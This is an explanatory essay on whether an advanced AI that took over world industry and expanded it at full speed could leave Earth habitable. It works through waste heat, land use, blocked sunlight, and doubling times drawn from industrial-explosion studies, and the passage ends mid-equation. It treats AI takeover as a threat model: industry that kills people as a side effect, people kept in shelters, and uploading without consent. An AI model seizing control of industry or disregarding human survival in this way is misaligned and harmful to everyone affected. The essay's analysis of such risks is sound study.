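# How AI expansion could leave Earth habitable, and how much delay that would cost

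## The question, and the energy figures behind it

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen to Earth if an advanced AI took control of the world's industry and expanded it as fast as physics allows. A common answer is that Earth would become unlivable as a side effect of this growth, even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone. Factories and computers give off heat, and enough of them would make the planet too hot for people and crops, and eventually for liquid water. Mines, power plants and solar panels would take up land that now grows food. Later, solar collectors built in space could block Earth's sunlight. The term "expanding AI" covers any AI system, or group of them, that controls industry and grows it as fast as it can in pursuit of some goal. The argument hardly depends on what the goal is.

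*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* states the pessimistic view clearly. It is a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. An expanding AI starts out on Earth, where it could cool its computers with the oceans until the water boiled away and use the planet's matter to build probes to other stars. Leaving these resources alone would delay it. Once it reaches space, it will also want the Sun's light, and the usual designs for capturing that light leave very little for Earth unless the builder deliberately provides for it.

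*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from much the same premise, that industrial expansion would probably kill everyone as a by-product if AIs held all power and had no reason to keep people alive. But Redwood Research disagrees sharply about how much keeping people alive would slow the expansion. It thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, so even a faint motive to spare people could be enough. The dispute is therefore about whether the delay would be small and, if so, whether an AI would accept it.

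Keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay an AI's expansion. An AI that left Earth's sunlight alone forever would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and it could still mine the rest of the Solar System. But the mines, chip plants, power stations and launch sites that any expansion needs at the start are all on Earth. Limiting what they may do would slow the opening stage and delay everything after it. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If several AIs are racing each other, one that starts slowly could also lose a large share of what they are competing for.

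All of this assumes an AI that does not exist. No current system runs mines, smelters, chip plants and rockets without people, and none has the control over industry that the argument assumes. The estimates are also rough, though the energy figures are much more reliable. Redwood Research describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from an essay series on how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow, similarly warns against taking its precise numbers too seriously.

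### Sunlight and human energy use

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Haynes, Lide and Bruno (2016), in *Geophysics, Astronomy, and Acoustics*, a part of the CRC Handbook of Chemistry and Physics, give 3.828 × 10²⁶ W, of which about 1,361 W falls on each square metre that faces the Sun at the top of Earth's atmosphere. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc some 6,370 km in radius, with an area of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ m². Multiplying the two gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. (If Anyone Builds It uses the same ratio, though the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too large.)

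The surface of a sphere has four times the area of its disc, so sunlight of 1,361 W/m² at Earth's disc averages out to 340 W/m² over the whole globe. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter in the latest full assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, reports that clouds, air and ground reflect about 100 of those 340 W/m² back to space. The planet absorbs the other 240, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W over its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m².

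A planet at a steady temperature sends out as much energy as it takes in, nearly all of it as infrared light. If industry adds heat, the surface warms until the outgoing infrared has risen enough to match, so it makes sense to compare any added heat with the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W that Earth already absorbs.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), an annual survey by a professional body for the energy sector, puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (600 × 10¹⁸ joules), 1.7% more than the year before. That averages about 19 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts) over the year. Other recent estimates range from 18 to a little over 20 TW, so 20 TW is a reasonable round number. Human energy use is therefore about one six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

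Heat from human energy use therefore does almost nothing to the global climate today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how growing energy use would affect Earth-like planets, puts it at 0.04 W/m², against 2.7 W/m² for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. According to the IPCC, the oceans, land, ice and air together gained heat between 2006 and 2018 about 20 times as fast as humanity was using energy in 2018. Present warming comes from trapped sunlight. Direct heat from machines becomes a planetary problem only when energy use is hundreds of times larger than today, which is where an expanding AI would be heading.

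### Why used energy ends up as heat

Any engine that turns heat into work must release some of that heat unused. An engine that takes in energy E and turns a fraction η of it into work immediately releases the other (1 − η)E as heat. Sadi Carnot found that η can be at most 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of the heat source and T_C that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. A power plant with steam at 800 K and a river at 300 K can therefore turn at most 62.5% of its heat into electricity, and real plants do worse. The energy think tank Ember, in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review, estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat.

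The useful third also ends up as heat, only later. A motor drives a conveyor belt, and friction warms the belt and the air. A lamp lights a room, and the walls absorb the light. A processor turns practically all of its electricity into heat at once. A small part of the energy never becomes heat on Earth, for instance light that escapes to space or chemical energy stored in freshly smelted metal. But Balbi and Lingam think it reasonable to set waste heat roughly equal to energy use, and they find that even a tenfold reduction in waste heat would change their results only modestly.

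An expanding AI would presumably want a great deal of computing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, which is true at a fixed level of efficiency. Chip designers have enormously increased the work chips do per joule, but an AI growing as fast as it can would have every reason to use such gains to compute more. Greater efficiency therefore allows more computation for the same heat but does little to limit the total heat.

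The source of the energy makes a large difference. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel would have kept their energy locked up if nobody had used them, so every joule they release is new heat for the planet. Wind and water power draw on energy that the Sun has already delivered. Solar panels on the ground are a mixed case. The sunlight they catch was arriving anyway, and most of it would have turned to heat without them, but a panel is darker than the average patch of Earth and reflects less back to space. Balbi and Lingam give the added heat as

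Q = P × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s),

where P is the power that the panels take up, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3) and A_s the share that the panels reflect. For perfectly black panels Q is 0.3 P, so solar power heats the planet less than a third as much as the same amount of power from fission. This is a best case, as they note, because it leaves out the losses in real panels, which have to absorb several watts of sunlight for every watt of electricity. And sunlight that mirrors or satellites redirect to Earth from elsewhere gets no such discount: it is extra energy from outside and heats the planet in full.

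Land limits how much solar power can be generated on the ground. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that covering all of Earth's land with panels would yield about 6 petawatts (PW, a thousand terawatts). That is about 300 times present human energy use, but it would leave no farms or forests. An expanding AI that stays on Earth can thus make the planet too hot to live on if it relies on nuclear power, or take the land everyone lives on if it relies on solar power.

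### Doubling

Factories can build more factories, and power plants can supply the energy to build more power plants, so industry can grow in proportion to its own size. An industry that does so doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. Starting from 20 TW, ten doublings multiply power by 1,024, to about 20 PW. Three more bring it to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ W, which is more than all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. About 31 more would bring it to the entire output of the Sun, which is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

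| | Watts | Multiple of present human use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 300 | 8.2 |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 | 12.6 |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 | 13.1 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 44.1 |

Earth would be far too hot to be habitable at the third row. In the simple climate model that Balbi and Lingam use, absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat supply. Doubling that supply would raise the average surface temperature from 288 K (15 °C) to about 342 K (69 °C), which is above the roughly 330 K at which they estimate a planet like Earth starts to lose its water.

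How soon this happens depends on the doubling time. Growth from a starting power P₀ to a final power P takes T × log₂(P/P₀), where T is the doubling time. At last year's growth rate of 1.7%, energy use doubles about every 41 years, so the 12.6 doublings in the third row would take about five centuries. In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rates of his day, heat from human activity would rival the Sun's in less than two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about a thousand years of when that growth began.

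Automation would shorten this a great deal. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an economy in which machines did all the work could double about once a year with current technology, which would cut five centuries to 12 or 13 years. Part 4 of the series examines a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible, with thin panels built to last a single year. Allowing for transport delays, it would double every ten days to a month. At two weeks per doubling, 12.6 doublings would take six months, but the solar industry would run out of land after about eight doublings, or roughly four months. Part 4 also leaves open whether the makers of robots and chips could keep up with the panels.

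With this kind of growth, nearly all the damage comes at the end. Five doublings before industry reaches a given limit, it is at about 3% of that limit. If industry doubles every two weeks, a planet where its heat is still a minor nuisance may be ten weeks from disaster, so an AI that meant to spare Earth would have to act while the problem still looked small.

The projected dates depend more on the doubling time than on the amount of heat considered tolerable. A tenfold error in the tolerable heat moves the date at which industry reaches it by only 3.3 doublings, whereas a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the time until every date wrong by a factor of ten. Delays also scale with the doubling time. A constraint that sets the expansion back by one doubling delays it by a year in an economy that doubles yearly and by two weeks in the fastest one. People who expect an extremely fast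 expansion therefore tend to estimate delays of fewer days, though they may also think that each day matters more.

### What would have to be different

An expanding AI would have to meet three kinds of constraint to leave Earth habitable. First, it would have to move heavy industry and most of its computing off Earth while the heat and the loss of land were still tolerable. It would probably begin with a seed factory, a small plant that builds more plants from the material of the Moon or an asteroid. Second, its machines in space would need radiators, surfaces that shed heat as infrared light, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Third, when it surrounded the Sun with a collector swarm, or Dyson swarm, of a vast number of separate solar collectors, it would have to keep open a sunlight corridor, a gap through which light still reaches Earth. The gap would have to follow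 Earth around its orbit, which is difficult because collectors nearer the Sun must circle it faster than Earth does or fall inward. The collectors would also give off infrared, and If Anyone Builds It says this would cook Earth unless the builder aimed it carefully elsewhere. The same page says that preserving Earth is probably possible, with effort.

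## What leaving Earth habitable would require

How much an expanding AI would have to give up depends on what it is trying to preserve. The most demanding target is an intact biosphere, in which forests, reefs, wild animals and the climate stay roughly as they are today. A livable surface is a less demanding target, where people can still live outdoors and grow their food but many wild species may disappear. An AI could also abandon the surface and keep people in sealed shelters or space habitats with artificial air and light. Finally, it could upload people, which means scanning their brains in enough detail to store them and perhaps run the scans later as software.

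Redwood Research ranks the options in the same order by how much the AI would give up, and points out that a faint motive might be enough only for the less demanding ones. An AI that cared very slightly about humans could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. A shelter for ten thousand people would prevent human extinction, but nearly everyone alive would still die. Sheltering all eight billion would be a large project. A person's food supplies about 120 W, and crops under lamps turn perhaps 1 or 2% of the electricity into food energy, so feeding everyone this way would take very roughly 50 to 100 TW, several times the power humanity uses today.

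People disagree about whether uploading counts as survival. Some hold that a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, so a running scan of someone would be that person. Others hold that the scan is only a copy, and that if scanning destroyed the brain, the person died, even if the copy believes otherwise. It is also uncertain whether software of this kind would be conscious, and a scan in storage has no experiences. Redwood Research counts uploading without consent as death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. That is a reasonable way to count victims, but it leaves each person to judge whether the upload would be them.

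Limits on heat, land and sunlight matter only if the AI wants to keep an intact biosphere or at least a livable surface. A shelter can work on a ruined planet if it has power and cooling, and stored scans need little more than a safe place. So only preserving the surface could noticeably slow an expansion.

### Deriving the heat budget

The heat budget is the extra heat, in watts, that industry can release on Earth before warming passes a chosen limit. The simplest way to work it out uses only the law of thermal radiation, by which a surface at absolute temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Balbi and Lingam start from this law and set the heat that reaches the surface equal to the heat that leaves it:

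S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,361 W/m²), A is the share that Earth reflects (0.3), and Q is the waste heat from industry, averaged over the globe. The factor τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. It is about 0.6 for Earth, so effectively about 60% of the infrared from the ground escapes to space.

If Q is small compared with the sunlight, the equation simplifies to

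ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / [S(1 − A)],

where T₀ is the temperature before the extra heat, about 288 K. The greenhouse factor has dropped out. Putting in the numbers, each degree of warming takes about 3.3 W/m² of extra heat. Full climate models give nearly the same figure for this effect on its own, 3.2 W/m² according to the IPCC. Over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², one degree would then take about 1.7 PW, some 85 times present energy use.

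That is too generous, because warming causes changes, called feedbacks, that warm the planet further. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt and uncover darker ground or sea. Clouds also change in ways that, on balance, add to the warming. With feedbacks included, the IPCC's central estimate is that the planet sheds only 1.16 W/m² more for each degree of warming. Its estimates for carbon dioxide (CO₂) give a similar number. Doubling the CO₂ in the air traps an extra 3.93 W/m² and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C, or 1.31 W/m² per degree.

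Each degree of warming corresponds to 1.2 to 1.3 W/m² of added heat, so a limit of one extra degree allows roughly 600 to 700 TW. This is about 30 times present human energy use, or five doublings.

This figure is very uncertain. The IPCC thinks it very likely that a doubling of CO₂ would cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, which corresponds to a budget of about 1,000 TW at 2 °C and 400 TW at 5 °C. The budget may also be shrinking. *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback* (2026) estimates from observed temperatures how strongly the planet resists warming, and finds that this resistance has weakened since about 2012, partly because of warm water in the northeast Pacific. Such patterns come and go, so this is only modest evidence about the long run, but the IPCC also expects the resistance to weaken as the planet warms.

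The calculation also treats a watt from a machine as equal to a watt that greenhouse gases trap. Balbi and Lingam partly check this against an earlier simulation by Mark Flanner, which found that waste heat in 2100 would warm the United States and western Europe by 0.44 to 0.54 °C, assuming about 1.2 W/m² there. Their formula gives 0.36 to 1.8 °C for the same heat. They call this decent agreement, but it's a weak test of the global figure because the range is wide and winds carry much of a region's heat elsewhere.

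The 640 TW budget applies to a steady state, and the oceans take time to warm. Even if none of the heat escaped to space, 640 TW would need about seven years to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by one degree. An AI could therefore exceed the budget several times over for a few months without much global warming, provided that it then stopped. Industry would also not release its heat evenly. If 640 TW came out over 1% of the world's land, it would amount to about 430 W/m² there, nearly twice the sunlight that an average square metre of Earth absorbs. Nobody could live in or near such a zone, even if the global average stayed within the limit.

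### How much warming is too much

One degree of warming is a convenient unit, but Earth could warm by more than that and stay habitable. Balbi and Lingam gather three thresholds from other research. Strona and Bradshaw (2018) modelled how species depend on one another and found that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Sherwood and Huber (2010) found that about 12 °C of warming could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is hot and humid enough. The third threshold is much higher, a surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), and leads to what climate scientists call a moist greenhouse. Water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, sunlight breaks it apart, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the oceans slowly disappear.

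The table gives the heat budget for each, first from Balbi and Lingam's formula and then with feedbacks at 1.25 W/m² per degree.

| Warming | Likely effect | Budget, radiation law alone | Budget with feedbacks | Multiple of present energy use, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | Less than greenhouse warming so far | 1.7 PW | 0.64 PW | 30 |
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10 PW | 3.8 PW | 190 |
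| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people | 22 PW | 7.7 PW | 380 |
| 42 °C | Oceans start to escape to space | 88 PW | no simple estimate | |

The feedback figures for 6 and 12 °C assume that feedbacks stay as they are now, so they are probably too high. Balbi and Lingam likewise describe their own model as a heuristic that holds Earth's reflectivity fixed and leaves out changes in the atmosphere, and they expect the real warming to exceed its estimates. The error hardly matters for their purpose of estimating how many centuries steady growth could last, but it matters more for setting a limit, since the radiation law alone overstates the budget by a factor of at least 2.5.

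Keeping the biosphere intact would probably require limiting extra warming to about 1 °C or less. Keeping the surface livable allows more warming, but not 12 °C, because harvests would fail in many places long before people could no longer survive outdoors. A limit of 2 to 4 °C seems a fair guess, which corresponds to 1.3 to 2.6 PW. Industry could therefore double only once or twice between the limit that protects most of nature and the one that barely protects farming.

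*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a much looser limit, the "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 K, where water boils. In Balbi and Lingam's formula this takes about 220 PW, well over a hundred times their figure for a one-degree limit. The Kelvin Limit is useful as an upper bound on growth of any kind, but people would die long before the surface got that hot. Boiling the oceans away would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, or a thousand years of heating at the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight.

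Greenhouse gases have already used up part of the margin for waste heat. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026), an international group's annual update of the IPCC's main measures, estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5 °C in about four years. If the limit is 2 °C above the pre-industrial temperature, the remaining 0.63 °C allows about 400 TW of waste heat. If the limit is 1.5 °C, the remainder allows only about 80 TW, four times present energy use, and this will fall to zero when warming reaches the limit. Carbon Brief's *Guest post*, by the same researchers, puts the current pace of warming at 0.27 °C per decade, which uses up as much of the margin each decade as 170 TW of steady waste heat would.

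The surface hasn't finished warming in response to the greenhouse gases already in the air. The IPCC estimates that between 2006 and 2018 the planet absorbed an average of 0.79 W/m² more than it emitted, or about 400 TW across its whole surface. If greenhouse gas levels stayed fixed, the surface would warm by roughly another 0.6 °C before that gap closed. If people stopped emitting CO₂, its level would slowly fall, which would prevent much of this warming.

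An expanding AI with plenty of energy could also remove CO₂ from the air. The CO₂ people have added since 1750 traps 2.16 W/m², or about 1.1 PW over the globe, so removing all of it would offset the heat from more than fifty times present energy use. Reflective particles in the upper air or sunshades in space could also offset heat, though Balbi and Lingam leave these out of their model. None of this would happen by default, and a heat budget that relies on it holds only as long as the AI keeps doing the work.

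### The source of the energy

How much electricity fits within the heat budget depends on its source. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and a fusion plant that drove steam turbines would probably do about the same. Since the electricity also ends up as heat, each watt of it adds about 3 W of heat. Fossil fuels add about as much heat per watt, but they are far worse overall because their CO₂ goes on trapping heat for centuries. Receivers could convert power beamed down from satellites into electricity with small losses, perhaps 15%. But all of the beamed power is new energy for Earth, so each watt of electricity would still add nearly 1.2 W of heat.

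Solar panels on the ground are harder to judge because the heat they add depends on how much sunlight the ground underneath would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* says solar and wind power are thermodynamically safe for computing because they only redirect heat that the Sun already supplies. This is about right for wind, although a very large number of turbines would change the weather, and wind could not supply anything close to the energy in question.

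Take a bright desert that receives 250 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Pale sand reflects about 40% of this and absorbs the other 150 W/m². Panels that reflect 10% absorb 225 W/m². At 20% efficiency they make 50 W/m² of electricity, which turns to heat wherever the AI uses it, and the remaining 175 W/m² warms the panels and the air on the spot. The planet ends up with 75 W/m² more heat than before, for 50 W/m² of electricity. In general,

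added heat per watt of electricity = (A_g − A_p) / η,

where A_g and A_p are the shares of sunlight that the ground and the panel reflect and η is the panel's efficiency. Balbi and Lingam's figure of at most 0.3 W per watt is much lower, because it ignores losses in the panels and uses the average reflectivity of the whole planet instead of the particular ground underneath.

| Source | Added heat per watt of electricity | Electricity within a 640 TW budget |
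|---|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion with steam turbines | 3 W | 210 TW |
| Power beamed from space | 1.2 W | 540 TW |
| Panels on bright desert (40% reflected) | 1.5 W | 430 TW |
| Panels on grassland or crops (20% reflected) | 0.5 W | 1,300 TW |
| Panels on dark forest or sea (10% reflected) | about 0 | no limit from heat |

The desert figure is somewhat high because dust and clouds would have kept some of the reflected light from escaping to space. More efficient panels would also lower it, to one watt of heat per watt of electricity at 30% efficiency. Balbi and Lingam also warn that large solar farms can either heat or cool the surrounding region, and that the effects of today's farms can't be confidently extrapolated to very large ones. Still, it would be hard to avoid harm by putting all the panels where nothing lives, because they add the most heat on the emptiest land and take light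 from forests or plankton on the surfaces where they add almost none.

### Sunlight and land

If collectors in space block part of Earth's sunlight, the planet cools. Earth absorbs 240 W/m², so losing 1% of the light takes away 2.4 W/m². At 1.25 W/m² per degree, this cools the surface by nearly 2 °C. By the same arithmetic, losing 3% would cool it by nearly 6 °C, about as much as in the last ice age. To stay within one degree of today's temperature, Earth can lose only about half a percent of its sunlight.

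An AI that blocked some of Earth's sunlight could in principle replace the lost warmth with waste heat. Half a percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs is close to the 640 TW that would warm it by a degree, so about that much waste heat would offset a half-percent loss. But plants need light as well as warmth, so blocking too much sunlight would reduce harvests and wild growth even if the temperature held steady. Infrared from collectors close to the line between Earth and the Sun would also warm Earth.

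Earth has about 149 million km² of land. Very roughly, crops take up 16 million km², pasture 32 million, forest 40 million, bare desert and rock 28 million, and ice 15 million. Most of the rest is scrub. To keep the surface livable at today's crop yields, an AI would have to leave at least the cropland and towns, about a ninth of all land, plus enough of everything else to keep rain falling and rivers running. If it took the pasture, people would have to give up much of their beef, lamb and milk. To keep the biosphere intact, it would have to leave the forests, the grasslands and much of the shallow sea, and build on barren land instead.

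Solar panels on barren land would reach the heat limit before they ran out of space. At 50 W/m², a one-degree warming budget would allow about 8.6 million km² of panels, close to the size of the Sahara. Covering all 28 million km² of barren land would yield about 1.4 PW of electricity. If all that land were as bright as pale sand, the panels would also add 2.1 PW of heat, enough to warm the planet by more than 3 °C. Much of it is darker, so the actual heat and warming would be lower. Floating panels on the open sea would avoid almost all of the heat problem, and covering a tenth of the ocean could supply about 1.4 PW at 40 W/m². They would also shade the plankton that feeds most marine life. Covering a carefully chosen tenth of the open ocean might be tolerable for people, but it would be hard to call the ocean intact.

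### Water and air

Cooling a factory with water only moves the heat elsewhere on Earth, because the vapour from a cooling tower releases the same heat where it condenses. Water cooling therefore doesn't enlarge the heat budget, and it is also limited by the supply of fresh water. Carrying off 640 TW by evaporation alone would take about 8,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, roughly twice what people now withdraw from all rivers, lakes and aquifers. Most of that would have to come from water used for farming or left in rivers.

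Seawater is more plentiful. Coastal plants that returned it 5 °C warmer would need to pump about 30 million cubic metres a second, roughly the flow of the Gulf Stream through the Florida Strait. This would not harm the global climate beyond the warming that the heat causes anyway, but it would harm the coasts unless the AI spread the outlets widely or moved them far from shore. Many corals die when water stays one or two degrees above its usual summer peak for weeks.

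Oxygen is a loose constraint on industry. Lowering it from 21% of the air to 19.5%, a common workplace safety limit, would require burning about 30,000 billion tonnes of carbon, several times what the world's known deposits of coal, oil and gas contain. CO₂ would cause trouble much sooner, and its warming has to fit within the same one degree as the warming from waste heat. A rise of about 26% in the CO₂ in the air would use up that degree. Since roughly half of emitted CO₂ stays in the air, industry could release about 1,700 billion tonnes in total, or about four decades of emissions at today's rate of some 40 billion tonnes a year. An industry thirty times as large, with today's mix of fuels and processes, would release that much in about a year and a half.

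Changing the power source would remove only part of industry's pollution. Cement makers release CO₂ from the limestone itself, and most steelmakers use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore, so an AI that ran these plants on sunlight would also have to change the chemistry or capture the CO₂. No single global limit applies to dust, acids and toxic metals, because the harm depends on where people breathe or drink them. But an industry thirty times today's size would have to emit about a thirtieth as much per tonne of product just to keep air pollution at its current level. That level already kills several million people a year.

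## Growing industry on Earth under a heat limit

Energy use would have to double about five times from today's level to reach 640 TW, the heat budget for one degree of warming. How quickly an expanding AI would reach that limit depends on how fast industry can copy itself once production needs no human workers. Published estimates of the doubling time range from about ten days to about a year and a half.

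### Estimates from factories, robots and trade tables

Rich economies grow slowly partly because they cannot manufacture workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff more factories. He argues that robots would remove this limit. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically, even if the machines did no research.

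Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that industry's first doublings would take about a year each, assuming today's machines and plenty of capable AI to direct them. A factory that makes factory equipment has copied itself once it has produced goods worth as much as itself. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour, and that better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

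Davidson and Hadshar check this against a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works around the clock and as well as a very good worker, it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for many years. A robot population that doubles every year constantly needs new factories, whose cost must be recovered much sooner. They therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then bring it back to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Their work, which they call a rough research note, gives about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

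Davidson and Hadshar also expect doublings to speed up as robot makers gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of production. If the doubling time started at one year and halved with every three doublings, the five doublings to the heat budget would take a little over three years. They think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can, but on their curve that is a long way off. They count 30 doublings from today's fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 10¹⁴. That many robots would use 10 PW even if each drew no more power than a human body, so growth would reach the heat budget four doublings earlier.

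Binder uses much more detailed data. His series opens with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which relies on input-output tables, the US government's record of what each of some 400 industries buys from every other. Binder replaced the workers in these tables with robots and computers, added the buildings and machines each industry needs, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into growth. In simplified form, he solves

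x = Ax + Dx + λKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the goods that industries use up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the stock of equipment. The growth rate is λ, and the doubling time is 0.69/λ.

If every plant ran day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance, the growth rate λ would be 0.79 a year. Poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels lower it to 0.70, and construction delays lower it further to 0.59, a doubling every 14 months. If plants never paused, λ would be 0.95, a doubling every nine months. In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction a fifth instead of a twentieth.

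These rates assume 2017 production methods, which suit human workers and wages. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Binder instead assumes that industry drops the offices and driver's cabs that robots don't need, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and borrows methods from tables going back to 1947, when American factories used more labour and less machinery. These changes raise the growth rate to between one and two per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

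Part 4 of the series finds that energy is the industry that limits how fast the others can grow. With robots in place and nothing spent on human staff, present technology would allow a growth rate of 1.15 a year, doubling the economy every seven months. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar farms would grow at only 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. A solar industry built with today's methods takes about 19 months to produce enough to replace itself, compared with 19 days for steelmaking and ten days for computing equipment. Construction delays would slow both economies somewhat. Part 3 gives a rate of 0.88 a year, including these delays, for an economy much like the faster one.

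Today's economy could not start at these speeds, because it has too many shops and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the next three doublings took 17 months each, all five would take about ten years. His model assumes a society that keeps consuming while it builds, and an AI that cared only about expansion would consume less. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows that the amount such an AI invested at first would change when fast growth began, but not how fast it became.

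### Energy payback time as a ceiling

Energy payback time is the time an energy source needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If an industry uses all its energy to build more of a source with payback time τ, its power grows at the rate 1/τ and doubles every 0.69τ, which is the shortest doubling time possible for that source. Present-day solar panels have a payback time of about a year, so they can double no faster than about every eight months, even if nothing else uses energy.

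A review of published studies puts the payback times of solar panels at one to four years, but physics does not require them to be that long. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader called these times a hard limit on any solar-powered factory. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Duckweed is a weak example because it generates no electricity and cannot build anything, but payback times do depend on panel design. Most of the mass in a commercial panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, and an industry that doubles every few weeks has little use for a panel that lasts so long.

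Binder's design in Part 4 replaces the panel with a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust to iron and back, supply power at night, and cables carry it up to 1,000 km. The whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers, so it needs 900,000 seconds, or just over ten days, to generate the energy used to build it. If every material were made with the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, this would take about three days.

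Ten days would allow a doubling every week, but this leaves out the factories. When industry grows slowly, a smelter's output over many years repays the energy that went into building it. When industry grows at rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so each tonne of product has to carry far more of that energy. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, takes about 16 days to turn out metal worth as much energy as the pot itself. Binder estimated this for 36 kinds of plant and arrived at

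10.4 λ + 154 λ² = 1,

with λ measured per day. The first term is the payback time without factories, and the second is their contribution. The solution is λ = 0.054 a day, which doubles the system every 13 days. The time needed to build the plants and process the materials raises this to 16. The range of ten days to a month covers four versions of the design, with up to twelve days of transport delay on every link in the supply chain. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days.

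Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts are unproven. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year (about 8,800 hours), but tests have run for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, to size the factories and estimate their construction times. He compared the ten most important plants with their counterparts in today's economy and found that most of his were between one and six times lighter, which seems plausible for machines that need to last only a year. The exception was the truck fleet, which was 19 times lighter because he assumed it would never stand idle.

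Materials could run short at about the point where industry uses up the heat budget. The budget allows about 430 TW of solar electricity on bright desert. By Binder's figures, that much solar capacity would need about 5 million tonnes of tin, against known reserves of 6 million, and about seven times the known reserves of caesium. An AI could redesign the panels to use a perovskite without caesium and open new mines for poorer tin ores, but it would have to do so during a few months of very fast growth.

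### Chips, mines and building times

A solar industry that doubles every two weeks would be of limited use if robots and chips doubled every year. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. Replying to comments as djbinder, he argued that chipmaking would not be the bottleneck at the slower growth rates of Part 1, because chip plants are a small part of the economy's equipment and an AI could build more of them to make up for long lead times. He conceded that growth could slow badly if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does. A tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing would cut the growth rate in Part 1 from 0.79 to 0.46 a year.

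Building times are a more general problem. In Part 3 Binder gives a simple model of an industry that would grow at rate a if every new machine started work at once, but whose machines in fact start after a delay L. Its actual growth rate λ satisfies

λ = a e^(−λL)

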